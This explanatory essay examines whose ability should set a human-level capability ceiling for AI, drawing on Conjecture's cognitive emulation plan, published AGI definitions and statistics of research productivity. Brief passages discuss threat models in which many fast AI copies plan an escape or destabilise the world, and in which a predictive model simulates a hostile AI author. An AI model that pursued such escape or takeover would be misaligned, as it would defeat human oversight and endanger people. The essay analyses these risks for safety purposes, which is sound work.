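# Choosing the reference human for a capability-capped AI system

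## What it means to hold an AI system at human level

A capability ceiling is the highest level of ability that a developer intends an AI system to have. Most AI development has no ceiling. Companies train each model to be as capable as their money and methods allow, then find out what it can do. A few safety proposals would instead stop at human level. Anyone who adopts one has to say whose level, and the reference human is the person, percentile, group or organisation whose performance sets the ceiling. For example, a chess program that could beat the world champion can be set to play like a member of the local club, and the club member is then the reference human.

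The case for stopping at human level rests on experience. Courts, contracts, audits, professional licences and line managers all developed around human minds, and they rely on unwritten assumptions that a person can read only so much in a day, has to sleep, cannot be in two places at once and wants to avoid prison. No court or manager can prove that a given employee is trustworthy, but together they mostly keep the damage one bad employee can do within limits a society can survive. The same rules might work for an AI system whose abilities stay in the human range, but nobody has experience applying them to a system far outside it.

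### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a London AI alignment company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour launched in 2022, turned this reasoning into a research programme. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. *Cognitive Emulation*, a short post the company published on 25 February 2023, proposed building systems with predictable limits first and leaving full alignment for later. Conjecture called such a system a CoEm. It did not claim the idea was original, and named Chris Olah, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano among the researchers with similar ideas. It withheld most technical details because other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could.

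A CoEm (cognitive emulation) should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", and Conjecture set out five principles for building one. One is to emulate human thought rather than the physical brain. The economist Robin Hanson had used the word "em" for a computer simulation of a physical human brain. Nobody can read the workings of such an em, so people who trust it are trusting the process that made it. Conjecture wanted a CoEm's own workings to be readable. Its steps should follow those of human reasoning, whether a neural network or ordinary code carries them out, and nothing unaccounted for should happen underneath.

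Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean computation that works without anyone knowing why, which includes most of modern machine learning and a good deal of human intuition. A CoEm would still contain some Magic, but its builders would keep the amount small and track where it is. Builders who manage that can also follow the third principle, which is to predict and bound a system's abilities. Conjecture complained that developers could not do this with the language models of the time. People were still finding new abilities in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, years after its release.

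The fourth principle contains the argument from experience. Conjecture wanted systems "as safe as humans", and safe for the same reasons. As a test, it proposed that replacing the people in any arrangement with CoEms should leave the arrangement working much as before. Last, Conjecture expected CoEms to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct and redirect them, at least to the loose degree that humans are. Humans are flexible about the goals they pursue. Speedrunners, who try to finish video games as fast as possible, put enormous effort into lowering an arbitrary number, and workers will do many kinds of task for pay. Conjecture hoped to keep this flexibility while leaving out emotions, values and desires, which it believed were largely separable from it.

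In the footnotes, Conjecture qualifies its proposal considerably. It does not claim that humans are inherently aligned, or that a human mind would stay sound through 100,000 years of improving itself. The benefit is only that people know fairly well the conditions under which human minds behave acceptably, so a CoEm in strange conditions carries no special guarantee. The proposal also does not address misuse, and a malicious or careless user could still cause a disaster. Conjecture described its aim as getting from a world where disaster always happens to one where avoiding it is possible. Another note replaces the claim that CoEms "limit" systems with the much weaker claim that they allow the user to limit them.

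Factoring out fear and desire fits badly with the rest of the plan. In a footnote, Conjecture lists emotional, cultural and self-preserving constraints among the things that laws take for granted in people. The threat of prison, for example, works only on someone who minds prison. If the builders factor out fear and desire, they may get a system with a clerk's abilities, but the institutions that deal with clerks will have lost one of their main ways of controlling it.

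### The humans nobody named

Conjecture never says which humans it has in mind, and the swap test depends on that choice. In a hospital, a CoEm that can replace a porter is very different from one that can replace a neurosurgeon. A single system that could replace any employee there would need all their abilities, and no human has them all.

Commenters raised a similar concern as soon as the post appeared. Several worried about emulations that are cleverer than the average person, and about copies, meaning running instances of a model. Once a model is trained, its developer can run as many copies as its computers will hold, at whatever speed they allow. One commenter imagined a smarter-than-average "civilization" of copies with the equivalent of thousands of years to plan its escape. A later commenter saw a dilemma, because one emulated person working at human speed is worth about as much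 as a new hire, while a thousand of them at a thousand times human speed make up a quite different AI system with its own dangers.

The dilemma matters because Conjecture hoped to use its CoEms for "vastly accelerating" alignment research. A system that matches an ordinary person working at an ordinary pace would not speed up that research much. The extra output has to come from a more capable reference human, more copies, or more speed, and the post sets no limit on any of these.

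On a June 2023 podcast, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), Leahy asked the host to imagine an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It has no emotions, never sleeps, has read every book and reasons ten times as fast as a person. Its owner runs a thousand copies and tells them to maximise money. Leahy, who was speaking of AI in general and not of a CoEm, thought that a thousand such sociopaths would probably be enough to destroy the world, or at least to start a third world war. This is a guess about an extreme case, and he offered no model behind it. Still, nothing in his example requires any one copy to have an insight that von Neumann could not have had. If he is even roughly right, a cap that limits only how clever each copy is leaves out much of what makes a group of them dangerous.

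Speed raises a similar difficulty even with a single copy. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* asks whether a system is still at human level if it writes in seconds a text that takes a person hours, or immediately answers an email that a busy person would leave for a week. The essayist suspects that societies depend on human slowness in ways nobody has listed. In an authoritarian country, for instance, a large protest usually has to grow out of a small one, which the police can break up while people are still finding each other and agreeing. Systems that coordinate much faster would take that time away from the police. Toppling an autocrat might be welcome, as the essayist says, but faster coordination would also upset any other arrangement that works only because people are slow.

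*Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* includes two points that bear on what a capability ceiling could be. The first is that if scientists completely understood a two-year-old's brain, they could say what the child can do now, but perhaps not what the same brain will do at thirty. A system that keeps learning poses the same problem. The second comes from Charlotte, one of the list's three contributors, who held that humans and advanced AIs can both carry out any computation in principle, so the useful question is whether a system can do a task in a feasible time with few enough errors. On that view, "human level" means little without a time limit and an error rate.

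One commenter challenged the argument from experience itself, asking where the knowledge of how to build safe human systems was, given that nobody seems able to build a corporation whose leaders behave well. The commenter cited the companies then racing to build AI. Another replied that food companies no longer routinely and knowingly put poison in food, as they did in Victorian times, so people must have learned something. Both have a point. The record is better for individuals, whom police and employers can usually handle, than for large organisations, so the argument from experience is weaker when the reference is a company rather than one person.

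*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* fairly restates the case from existing institutions, then asks why an artificial limit at human level should make a system any safer than an ordinary opaque model. The essayist quotes Leahy from the Future of Life Institute interview *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023), where he expected that someone could make a CoEm superhuman just by changing some variables, and that anyone who did so would die. The chess program's setting can also be raised. Such a limit therefore depends on who controls the settings, and the essayist was uneasy that Conjecture's answer amounted to a locked vault guarded by the right people.

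### What Conjecture has said since

The company promised to answer readers' questions in a follow-up post within a couple of weeks. Some time later, a commenter asked whether the post was still coming.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) gives a partial answer. It describes libraries of "human-level AI macros", small readable programs that each do one task, with a person in the loop, and it rules out autonomous agents and swarms. That deals with the thousand von Neumanns, at least on paper. Conjecture said that the approach, if it worked, would turn the risk of AI pursuing the wrong goals into a risk of people misusing it. But the July text doesn't set a level either. It refers to all human labour "from writing an email to designing a spaceship", and designing a spaceship takes more than one person.

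By December 2024, emulating human thought had moved to the last phase of the plan. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) lays out five phases. The first four cover infrastructure, a new programming language, ways to combine many small AI programs, and ways to teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time. The fifth is cognitive emulation, though Leahy and Alfour reported having already done a fair amount of work on it. They left their account of what human cognition is and how to achieve it for "another day", and repeated that the approach does not solve misuse. They came closest to a reference human when they described the programs they wanted AI to run as instructions one could write on a sheet of paper and expect an intern to follow reasonably well. Yet the milestones of the last phase include the tricks that research mathematicians pass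 on mostly by word of mouth, which are well above an intern's level.

The following spring, the newest articles listed on Conjecture's website were the roadmap and two tutorials on building simple games with its software. No later statement of the emulation plan has turned up. In July 2026 Leahy, by then also U.S. executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, was arguing for a ban on developing superintelligence and calling the problem political rather than technical. Anyone who wants to build or judge a human ceiling will have to choose the reference human without Conjecture's help.

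### Four candidates

The hints scattered through these texts point to four quite different people, if a team may count as one.

The median worker is the person in the middle when an employer ranks everyone who does a job from worst to best. In a call centre with 101 agents, that is the 51st. The credentialed expert is someone who has passed the trade's test, such as a licensed electrician. A licence sets only a minimum, so experts' skill varies a good deal above it. The best individual is the person nobody else can match, such as the reigning world chess champion. A team can do what none of its members can do alone. For example, a heart operation takes a surgeon, an anaesthetist and several nurses.

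Percentiles put the first three on one scale. A person at the 90th percentile does better than 90 of every 100 people in a comparison group, and the median is the 50th percentile. The choice of group matters as much as the number. For example, the median surgeon is at a very high percentile for surgical skill among all people. Existing definitions of human-level AI use different groups.

The gap between candidate reference humans depends on how the ability is distributed. Height varies little, and the tallest person in a crowd of a thousand is nowhere near twice as tall as the median. Book sales are heavy-tailed, with a small share of authors accounting for a large share of the total. Such a distribution commonly arises when many factors multiply. Suppose a researcher's output is the product of eight factors, such as choosing a good problem, designing the experiment and writing it up. Someone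 25 per cent better than the median at each one produces 1.25⁸, or about six times, the median output. If the eight factors were added instead, the same person would produce 25 per cent more than the median.

When many independent factors multiply, the result tends towards a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the logarithm has standard deviation σ, a person z standard deviations above the middle produces e^(zσ) times the median. With σ = 1, chosen only for illustration, the 90th percentile (z ≈ 1.28) produces about 3.6 times the median, the 99th about 10 times and the best in a thousand about 22 times, while the top tenth of people produce about 39 per cent of the total. With σ = 0.1, the best in a thousand would produce only about 36 per cent more than the median, so the choice of reference human would matter little.

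After choosing a reference human, a developer still has to build a system at that level. Conjecture's approach is to write out human reasoning in steps that people can read. Another approach is imitation learning, which trains a model to predict the actions of certain people, called demonstrators, without rewarding it for results. To get a system at the level of an electrician, a developer would record electricians at work and train on the recordings, though researchers disagree about whether a model trained this way stays at its demonstrators' level. Large language models are first trained with a loose form of imitation learning. They learn to predict text by millions of writers, from schoolchildren to Nobel laureates, so their demonstrators don't correspond to any one reference human.

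## Writing down who the reference human is

A definition of the reference human is good enough if two people who read it separately would pick the same sort of person. Most published attempts come from researchers who want to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can do, or from companies deciding in advance when a model would count as dangerous. A usable definition has to specify the population, the skill level within it, whether the system must match one whole person or can match different people at different tasks, the conditions under which the human and the system work, and the date at which to fix the human baseline.

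### The five choices

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI systems into "Levels of AGI", reviews nine existing definitions of AGI. One of the best known, from the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, describes a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, but doesn't specify which people. *Position* uses adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a much wider group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

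The two populations give similar answers for reading a bus timetable and very different ones for surgery. Take a country with 50 million adults, of whom 10,000 are surgeons. The top 1 per cent of all adults at surgery is 500,000 people, including every surgeon and 490,000 others, so the person at the 99th percentile has probably never performed surgery. The 99th percentile of surgeons is roughly the hundredth-best surgeon in the country. It is easy to confuse the two populations. For example, Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people can draw, although by their own rule the comparison should be with people who can draw.

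The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also noticed that a small or badly trained profession sets a low bar and a crowded one sets a high bar, for reasons unrelated to the work. So the group defines the median professional as the median person if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for that job. This makes professions comparable, but nobody can test that person because they are hypothetical.

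Prize winners also make a poor reference population. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has described the AI he expects as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" across most relevant fields. Laureates are few, they won for one discovery that may be decades old, and a physics laureate has no special expertise in medicine. The phrase conveys roughly how capable Amodei thinks the system will be, but nobody could build a test from it.

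The reference human also needs a level within the chosen population. Morris and colleagues use the 50th percentile ("Competent"), the 90th ("Expert"), the 99th ("Exceptional") and better than every human ("Superhuman"). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey, uses the 90th-percentile professional in its definition of AGI, but a footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A percentile of a large group is fairly stable, while a maximum depends on one person and jumps whenever a prodigy appears.

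The AI Futures Project also defines its milestones mostly by comparison with the best humans. Its "superhuman AI researcher" matches the best human researcher in research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile questions and experiments, and can take over all of a company's AI research. Its "top-human-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a higher milestone, which Eli Lifland, who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, defined in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* as much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. When the host asked why the scenario has superhuman AI arriving so soon, Lifland first checked which milestone the host meant, because the answer depends on the milestone.

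The third choice is whether the reference is one person or a different person for each task. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) chose one person in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", and explicitly exclude "a superhuman aggregate" of everything educated people know between them. They divide human thinking into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the score. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57 per cent, with 9 of 10 points for general knowledge and none for storing new long-term memories. Morris and colleagues compared AI with people task by task. Their "Competent AGI" must reach the level of the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks.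 They did not specify what share counts as "most", but guessed that it would be very high and probably short of 100 per cent.

Time, tools and pay change what the same person can do. A club chess player with a day to think about each move is much stronger than the same player with a second, and somebody taking a test for a small flat fee may not try as hard as they would with a job at stake. Tools are contentious because they now include AI. Morris and colleagues point out that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids isn't very informative, since the driver it would replace has them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says people and machines should get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and outside tools.

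The conditions under which the system performs also need to be written down. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls the well-educated adult a precisely specified reference, but objects that the definition leaves open whether performance that depends on a person's prompting is enough. If the definition serves as a ceiling, such performance should count, because users will try hard to get the best out of the system. Cost is another condition. The Forecasting Research Institute requires that running the system cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The AI Futures Project gives its expert-dominating system three months of preparation and the resources of a large technology company.

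Finally, the description of the reference human needs a date. If the reference human is an accountant with the usual software, and that software comes to include AI, the accountant gets better with every release and the capability cap rises without anyone deciding to raise it. The Forecasting Research Institute used professionals' 2025 performance as its baseline. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a threshold for models that help each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong "mid-career research engineer" assistant would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

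Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, sets a date in one threshold but not in another. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers a system that lets a well-funded team do what would otherwise take "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". One footnote puts the number of these specialists in the hundreds, and another explains that "otherwise" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold for automated AI research covers models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It gives no date for that staff, which will change as the company hires. A doubling of the pace of AI progress also meets this threshold, and that test doesn't refer to any human.

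A date inside the definition doesn't help much if the company rewrites the definition. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026, and the May 2026 update revised the threshold for novel weapons. There may be good reasons for each change, but anyone who judges a capability ceiling should ask who can change its definition.

### Comparing the definitions

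| Definition | Population | Level | Whole person or task by task | Conditions | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, "Levels of AGI" | Adults who have the skill | 50th, 90th or 99th percentile, or above all humans | Task by task, over most tasks | Human use of tools left open | Not fixed |
| AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* | Professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th percentile | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation | At most 5 times the cost of human labour | 2025 |
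| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI | Well-educated adults | "Highly proficient", no percentile | Whole person, ten abilities | Tests adapted from human ones, including tests of speed | Not fixed |
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | Human AI researchers | The best one | One occupation | Compared with a project that has only human researchers | Present day |
| AI Futures Project, top-human-expert-dominating AI | Top human experts | The best | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Three months' preparation, a large company's resources | Present day |
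| Anthropic, automated AI research | Its own research scientists and engineers | All of them | The whole staff | At most 5 times the cost | Not fixed |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | World-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds | One of them | One specialist's role | Used by a well-funded team | 2023 AI models |

The definitions in the table all set a minimum that a system must reach, so a developer cannot turn one into a cap by promising to stay below it. Morris and colleagues point out that a "Competent AGI" may be Superhuman at some tasks. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, a system could do more than any human ever has and still not count as AGI. It could beat 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation except one, or beat them in every occupation but at six times the cost.

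The score from Hendrycks and colleagues has the same problem. It caps the marks for each ability, so a system far better at mathematics than any educated adult gets only 10 per cent for it and can still have a modest total. They say that current systems are narrower than educated people overall but far smarter on some specific tasks.

A ceiling reverses the requirement, so the system must not exceed the reference human at any task. Read literally, this would ban a pocket calculator, because it beats everyone at long division. A practical ceiling therefore needs a list of the tasks it covers or of the harmless tasks it leaves out. Writing that list is harder than picking a percentile, because someone has to decide whether, for example, searching ten thousand documents in a minute is more like long division or more like espionage.

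### A person who does not exist

Suppose the developer lists tasks and sets the ceiling for each at the level of the best human. Some person can do each task that well, but no one can do all of them, so a system at the ceiling would match no human who has ever lived. The same problem arises when the ceilings are set well below the best human's level.

If ten skills are independent, meaning that someone's rank in one doesn't help predict their rank in the others, the chance that a random person is at or above the 99th percentile in all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. With about eight billion people alive, it would take some 12 billion Earths to expect to find one such person. At the 90th percentile the chance is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so we would still expect fewer than one on this Earth. Even at the median the chance is 0.5¹⁰, so only about one person in a thousand could match a system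 that is average at ten unrelated skills.

Real skills aren't independent. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that their ten abilities depend on each other, so that advanced mathematics, for example, draws on both mathematical knowledge and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. A person who reasons well should therefore do better than average at many things. A simple model of this gives each person a general ability G and a separate knack Eᵢ for each skill i, all following bell curves, and sets

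skill i = √ρ · G + √(1 − ρ) · Eᵢ

where ρ is the correlation between any two skills. With ρ = 0 this is the independent case. With ρ = 1 all the skills rise and fall together, and one person in a hundred is at the 99th percentile in all ten. With ρ = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, the answer comes out at about one in 100,000, or roughly 75,000 people worldwide.

So correlation raises the number of people who qualify from none to the population of a small town. A longer list of skills lowers it again. With a hundred skills instead of ten and the same ρ, about one person in 40 million qualifies, or some 200 people, and a job that a capable AI system might take on can easily involve more than a hundred skills. The model probably also overestimates how many people qualify when the skills are professional ones. General ability helps with both surgery and tax law, but each takes years to learn,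 and years spent on one are not available for the other.

Even a reference human described as a well-educated adult tends to become a composite of several people. Hendrycks and colleagues' sample general knowledge questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in Greek and Roman sculpture. A well-educated adult might know any one of these, but far fewer know all three, and full marks also require calculus, rhythm, quick reactions and a good memory for films. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, and that this is different from having a college degree.

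*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) takes the objection further and argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. On these grounds it rejects the well-educated adult as a reference. It also criticizes Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis's definition, a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". It proposes instead to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That may or may not be a better way to define AGI, but it offers little to someone who wants a ceiling, because a system that adapts very fast won't stay at one level. Its point about specialization is still useful here, because if people are specialists, a system that can do anything some human can do has a range of abilities that no society has had to manage in one person.

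This matters because people's need for each other is part of what makes them safe to live with. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is based on the assumption that the scarce specialist is the main obstacle. A group that has to recruit one of a few hundred such people may pick someone who refuses or calls the police. With a composite system, the group doesn't need to recruit the specialist, or the lawyer, the programmer and the forger. Morris and colleagues raise a related worry that an uneven system might become strong at chemical engineering before it becomes strong at ethical reasoning.

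One way to avoid a composite reference human is to set the ceiling at the whole profile of one kind of person, such as someone with a licensed electrician's skill with wiring and an ordinary school-leaver's ability at everything else. The resulting system has a mix of abilities that a real person could have, so the argument from experience with human institutions applies to it fairly well. However, it is less convenient to sell than one system that does every job, and a customer who buys separate electrician, lawyer and chemist systems can recreate some of the composite.

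### Any conceivable human

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, arrive at a much wider limit. They treat a large language model as a predictor that takes the prompt as evidence about the world and predicts how the text would continue in such a world. If the prompt looks like the start of a mathematician's notes, the model predicts what a mathematician would write next. This becomes dangerous when a user asks for something a human would be very unlikely to write, because the most likely author is then an advanced AI, possibly a hostile one, and the model predicts what that AI would write.

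The most cautious response is to ask for nothing above human level. They first consider stopping at what a median human could do. With careful prompting, such as setting the scene in a past when no advanced AI existed, they hope to extend the safe range to what "any conceivable human or group of humans" could do, which they call "max human". Past that point, they argue, a request practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI author. They also advise against asking for more than the model can deliver, since that adds risk without adding ability. They suggest writing a series of prompts that are less and less likely to have a human author, measuring how well the model does on each, and stopping when the results stop improving.

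Their limit leaves all five choices loose. The population includes people who have never existed, and so can't be recruited to sit a test, and a whole society may stand in for a person. The limit also applies to one task at a time. Hubinger and colleagues call a system "narrowly superhuman" based on its performance on individual tasks, and the term still covers a model that simulates many such minds for long stretches of simulated time. Leahy's thousand copies of von Neumann, which he thought could probably destroy the world, would be well within this limit.

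Still, the proposal gives developers who train by imitation a reason to worry about the composite. Hubinger and colleagues assume that the model always gives some probability to a hostile AI having produced whatever it sees, and that this probability stays about the same however strange the prompt is. Suppose it is one in a billion. The probability that a person is at the 99th percentile in ten independent skills is one in 10²⁰, so if either could have written the text, the AI is a hundred billion times more likely to be its author. Ten specialists writing together are a far better explanation than one person with all ten skills. On this reasoning, a prompt that asks for a team's report should be safer than one that asks for the same report from a single person, even though both reports show the same abilities.

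Speed works in the same way. They note that a year's research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year, so a large body of work that turns up suddenly suggests an AI author. The limit therefore depends on conditions such as time, though no one has written down their values. It can also vary with a model's training data. A model trained on recent text, much of it written by AI systems, has more reason to suspect an AI author than one trained on text from 2015, so the same request might be within the limit for the older model but not for the newer one.

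Hubinger and colleagues admit that the wider limit is worth having only if abilities between the human median and maximum can reduce the danger from AI in ways that median abilities cannot.

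## How much more the best researchers produce

Scientists are a good group for measuring how much more the best people achieve than the median person, because they sign and date their work, which makes it easy to count. Counts going back a century show very large gaps. But a paper count reflects funding, fame and luck as well as skill, and a model trained on a scientist's work would pick up only some of these.

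### Counting papers

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors listed in *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916. The number of authors with N papers fell roughly as 1/N². For every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. If this law held exactly, the top authors' share of all papers would keep growing with the size of the record. The top 1 per cent of authors would account for about 19 per cent of papers if nobody wrote more than 100, and about 38 per cent if the limit were 1,000. The mathematician Paul Erdős wrote or co-wrote 1,475, according to *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of *The Science of Science*.

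William Shockley collected the publication records of researchers at several American laboratories and reported in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) that some produced new science at least fifty times as fast as others. That is not a comparison with the median. He found that output was lognormal, and a lognormal curve is symmetric in its logarithms, so a fifty-fold gap between the two ends would put the top researcher at only about seven times the median. Performance in sport varies much less. At the 2016 Olympics, the bronze medallist in the men's 100 metres was only 1 per cent slower than the winner.

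To explain the shape, Shockley suggested that a scientist has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper:

1. think of a good problem
2. make progress on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. learn from criticism
7. submit the paper
8. make the changes that the journal asks for

If the hurdles are independent, the chances of clearing them multiply, as the eight factors did in the earlier example. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post by an ecologist, repeats Shockley's example of someone who is 50 per cent better than average at each of the eight hurdles and so publishes 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. Someone who almost never clears one hurdle publishes almost nothing, however good they are at the others.

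Because output is the product of the eight skills, a developer who sets a ceiling on each skill must also multiply them together to find out how much output the ceilings allow. If the skills are independent and lognormal with equal spread, a system at the 90th percentile on all eight hurdles has an output √8 × 1.28, or about 3.6, standard deviations above the median on a log scale. Only about one researcher in 7,000 produces that much. At the 99th percentile on each hurdle, the system's output would match that of one researcher in tens of billions, which is more people than are alive.

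The lognormal shape is weak evidence for the hurdles, because other processes produce similar curves. Some readers of the blog post pointed to the Matthew effect, in which early credit attracts more credit. Others noted that a scientist who is bad at one hurdle can find a co-author who is good at it.

### From a share to a multiple

Studies often report the share of total output that the top 1 per cent produce, but someone choosing a reference human needs to know how many times the median a given person produces. If output is lognormal, the standard deviation σ of its logarithm determines both.

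As before, a person z standard deviations above the middle produces e^(σz) times the median, so to find the total output we weight each point of the bell curve by e^(σz). The curve's own exponent is −z²/2, and

σz − z²/2 = σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2

so the weighted curve is again a bell curve, only moved σ to the right. The share of output from everyone above a cut-off z is the part of the moved curve above z:

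share of the top p = Φ(σ − z)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x, and z is the cut-off for the top fraction p (2.326 for the top 1 per cent).

Suppose the top 1 per cent produce 20 per cent of the total. Φ(x) equals 0.20 at x = −0.842, so σ = 2.326 − 0.842 = 1.484. The person at the 99th percentile then produces about 32 times the median. The person at the 99.9th percentile, 3.09 standard deviations up, produces e^(1.484 × 3.09), or about 98 times the median. That same person produces only about 33 times the mean, because a few very productive people pull the mean up to e^(σ²/2), or three times the median.

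The conversion is accurate only if output follows a lognormal distribution. If everyone's output instead follows a power law, the family of curves that includes Lotka's law, and the top 1 per cent still produce 20 per cent of the total, the 99.9th percentile produces about 57 times the median instead of 98. But the best person in a million produces about 5,100 times the median under the power law, compared with about 1,200 under the lognormal. Telling the two curves apart takes a lot of data, and the existing data can't show which is right, so any claim about the best scientist who ever lived depends heavily on the choice of curve.

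### Which job and which group

In *How much does performance differ between people?*, an informal literature review from 2021, Daniel and Todd found that the gap between top performers and everyone else varies greatly between fields. The top 1 per cent of mail carriers produced 3 per cent of the output, and the top 1 per cent of cooks 3.7 per cent. Among scientists with long careers, the top 1 per cent wrote 4 per cent of the papers and received about 7 per cent of the citations. The top 1 per cent of the world's earners had 21 per cent of income in 2005. Among companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 1 per cent held over 80 per cent of the founders' equity.

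The figures for mail carriers and cooks look about twice as high as they should be. In another of Daniel and Todd's tables, the best mail carrier in 10,000 produces 1.7 times as much as the median, so the top 1 per cent can't average three times the mean, as a 3 per cent share requires. The spreads they list imply shares of about 1.5 per cent for mail carriers and 1.9 per cent for cooks. Daniel and Todd warn that they weren't "maximally diligent" in checking their spreadsheets. Correcting the figures widens the contrast between ordinary jobs and scalable ones. For a mail carrier, it hardly matters whether the reference human is the median or the best in a thousand, who produces 1.6 times as much.

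*Cumulative Advantage* (Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues, 2016) examined which jobs have heavy-tailed output, using 633,876 observations in 229 datasets. The data cover about 625,000 people in research, entertainment, politics, sport, sales, manufacturing and other work. The study measured how heavy each distribution's tail was, whereas earlier studies had sorted distributions into normal or not normal. A power law was more likely in jobs that were complex or left workers free to decide how to work. It was also more likely where past output made new output easier, as when a travel agent's old clients book again, and where a few people could take most of the rewards. Hard limits on how much one person could produce made a power law less likely.

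Research has most of the features that go with heavy tails. Aguinis and colleagues counted results, while a rival group of psychologists measured behaviour, meaning how people do their work, and concluded in 2014 that performance follows a normal curve. The rival group accepted that the result counts were far from normal. Both findings can be true, because ordinary differences in behaviour at each of Shockley's eight hurdles multiply into large differences in the number of papers. Imitation learning copies behaviour, so an imitator could inherit the small advantages at each hurdle and the large advantage in output that they produce.

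The choice of comparison group changes the numbers as much as the choice of job. In a study of more than 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011, fewer than 1 per cent managed at least one paper every year. According to *Productivity of a Scientist*, this core put out 41.7 per cent of all papers and 87.1 per cent of those with more than 1,000 citations. Treating the core as the top 1 per cent of a lognormal distribution gives a σ of about 2.1 and puts the best in a thousand at roughly 700 times the median. That overstates the gap in ability, because the core shares many of its papers with co-authors and because many of the 15 million published once or twice and left science, so the median member is closer to a former doctoral student than to a working scientist. Among scientists who kept publishing for decades, the top 1 per cent write 4 per cent of the papers, and the best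 in a thousand writes about six times as many as the median.

### Skill, head starts and luck

The most productive scientists tend to stay productive, which would not happen if their output were all luck. Kwiek and Szymula, in *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes*, followed some 325,000 scientists from 38 OECD countries who were still publishing in 2022 after at least 25 years. They ranked the scientists by output within each discipline at each career stage. Of those in the top fifth early on, 60 per cent were still there in mid-career, and 60 per cent of the mid-career top fifth stayed there late in their careers. Chance alone would give 20 per cent. Only 1.6 per cent of the bottom fifth rose to the top fifth by mid-career. The results were nearly the same for four ways of counting output, with and without adjustments for co-authors and journal prestige.

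Luck can't explain that much persistence, but differences in skill aren't the only other explanation. Kwiek and Szymula discuss two theories that predict persistence. On the "sacred spark" theory, some scientists have more ability and drive. On the theory of cumulative advantage, an early success brings resources that make the next success easier. Suppose two equally skilled researchers start with the same output, but one has a better first grant, which lets her increase her output 10 per cent a year faster than the other. After 20 years she produces almost seven times as much, and she has looked like the better scientist in every ranking along the way. The sample also omits everyone who stopped publishing before 25 years, so it provides little evidence about people whose careers ended early.

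Aguinis and colleagues stress that none of this requires anyone to improve. A quarterback throws more often to the receiver who caught the last few passes, so that receiver scores more touchdowns without running any faster. Similarly, strong researchers seek out a colleague with a good record, and an editor may be more likely to accept her paper because of her name. Citations can be even more concentrated, since people tend to cite the paper that everyone else cites. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* points out that citations could therefore have a heavy tail even if scientific ability did not. A reader who commented on Daniel and Todd's review asked whether a funder should spend 1,000 more on the best scientist's work because it gets 1,000 more citations. The funder should not if the second-best scientist would have done nearly the same work.

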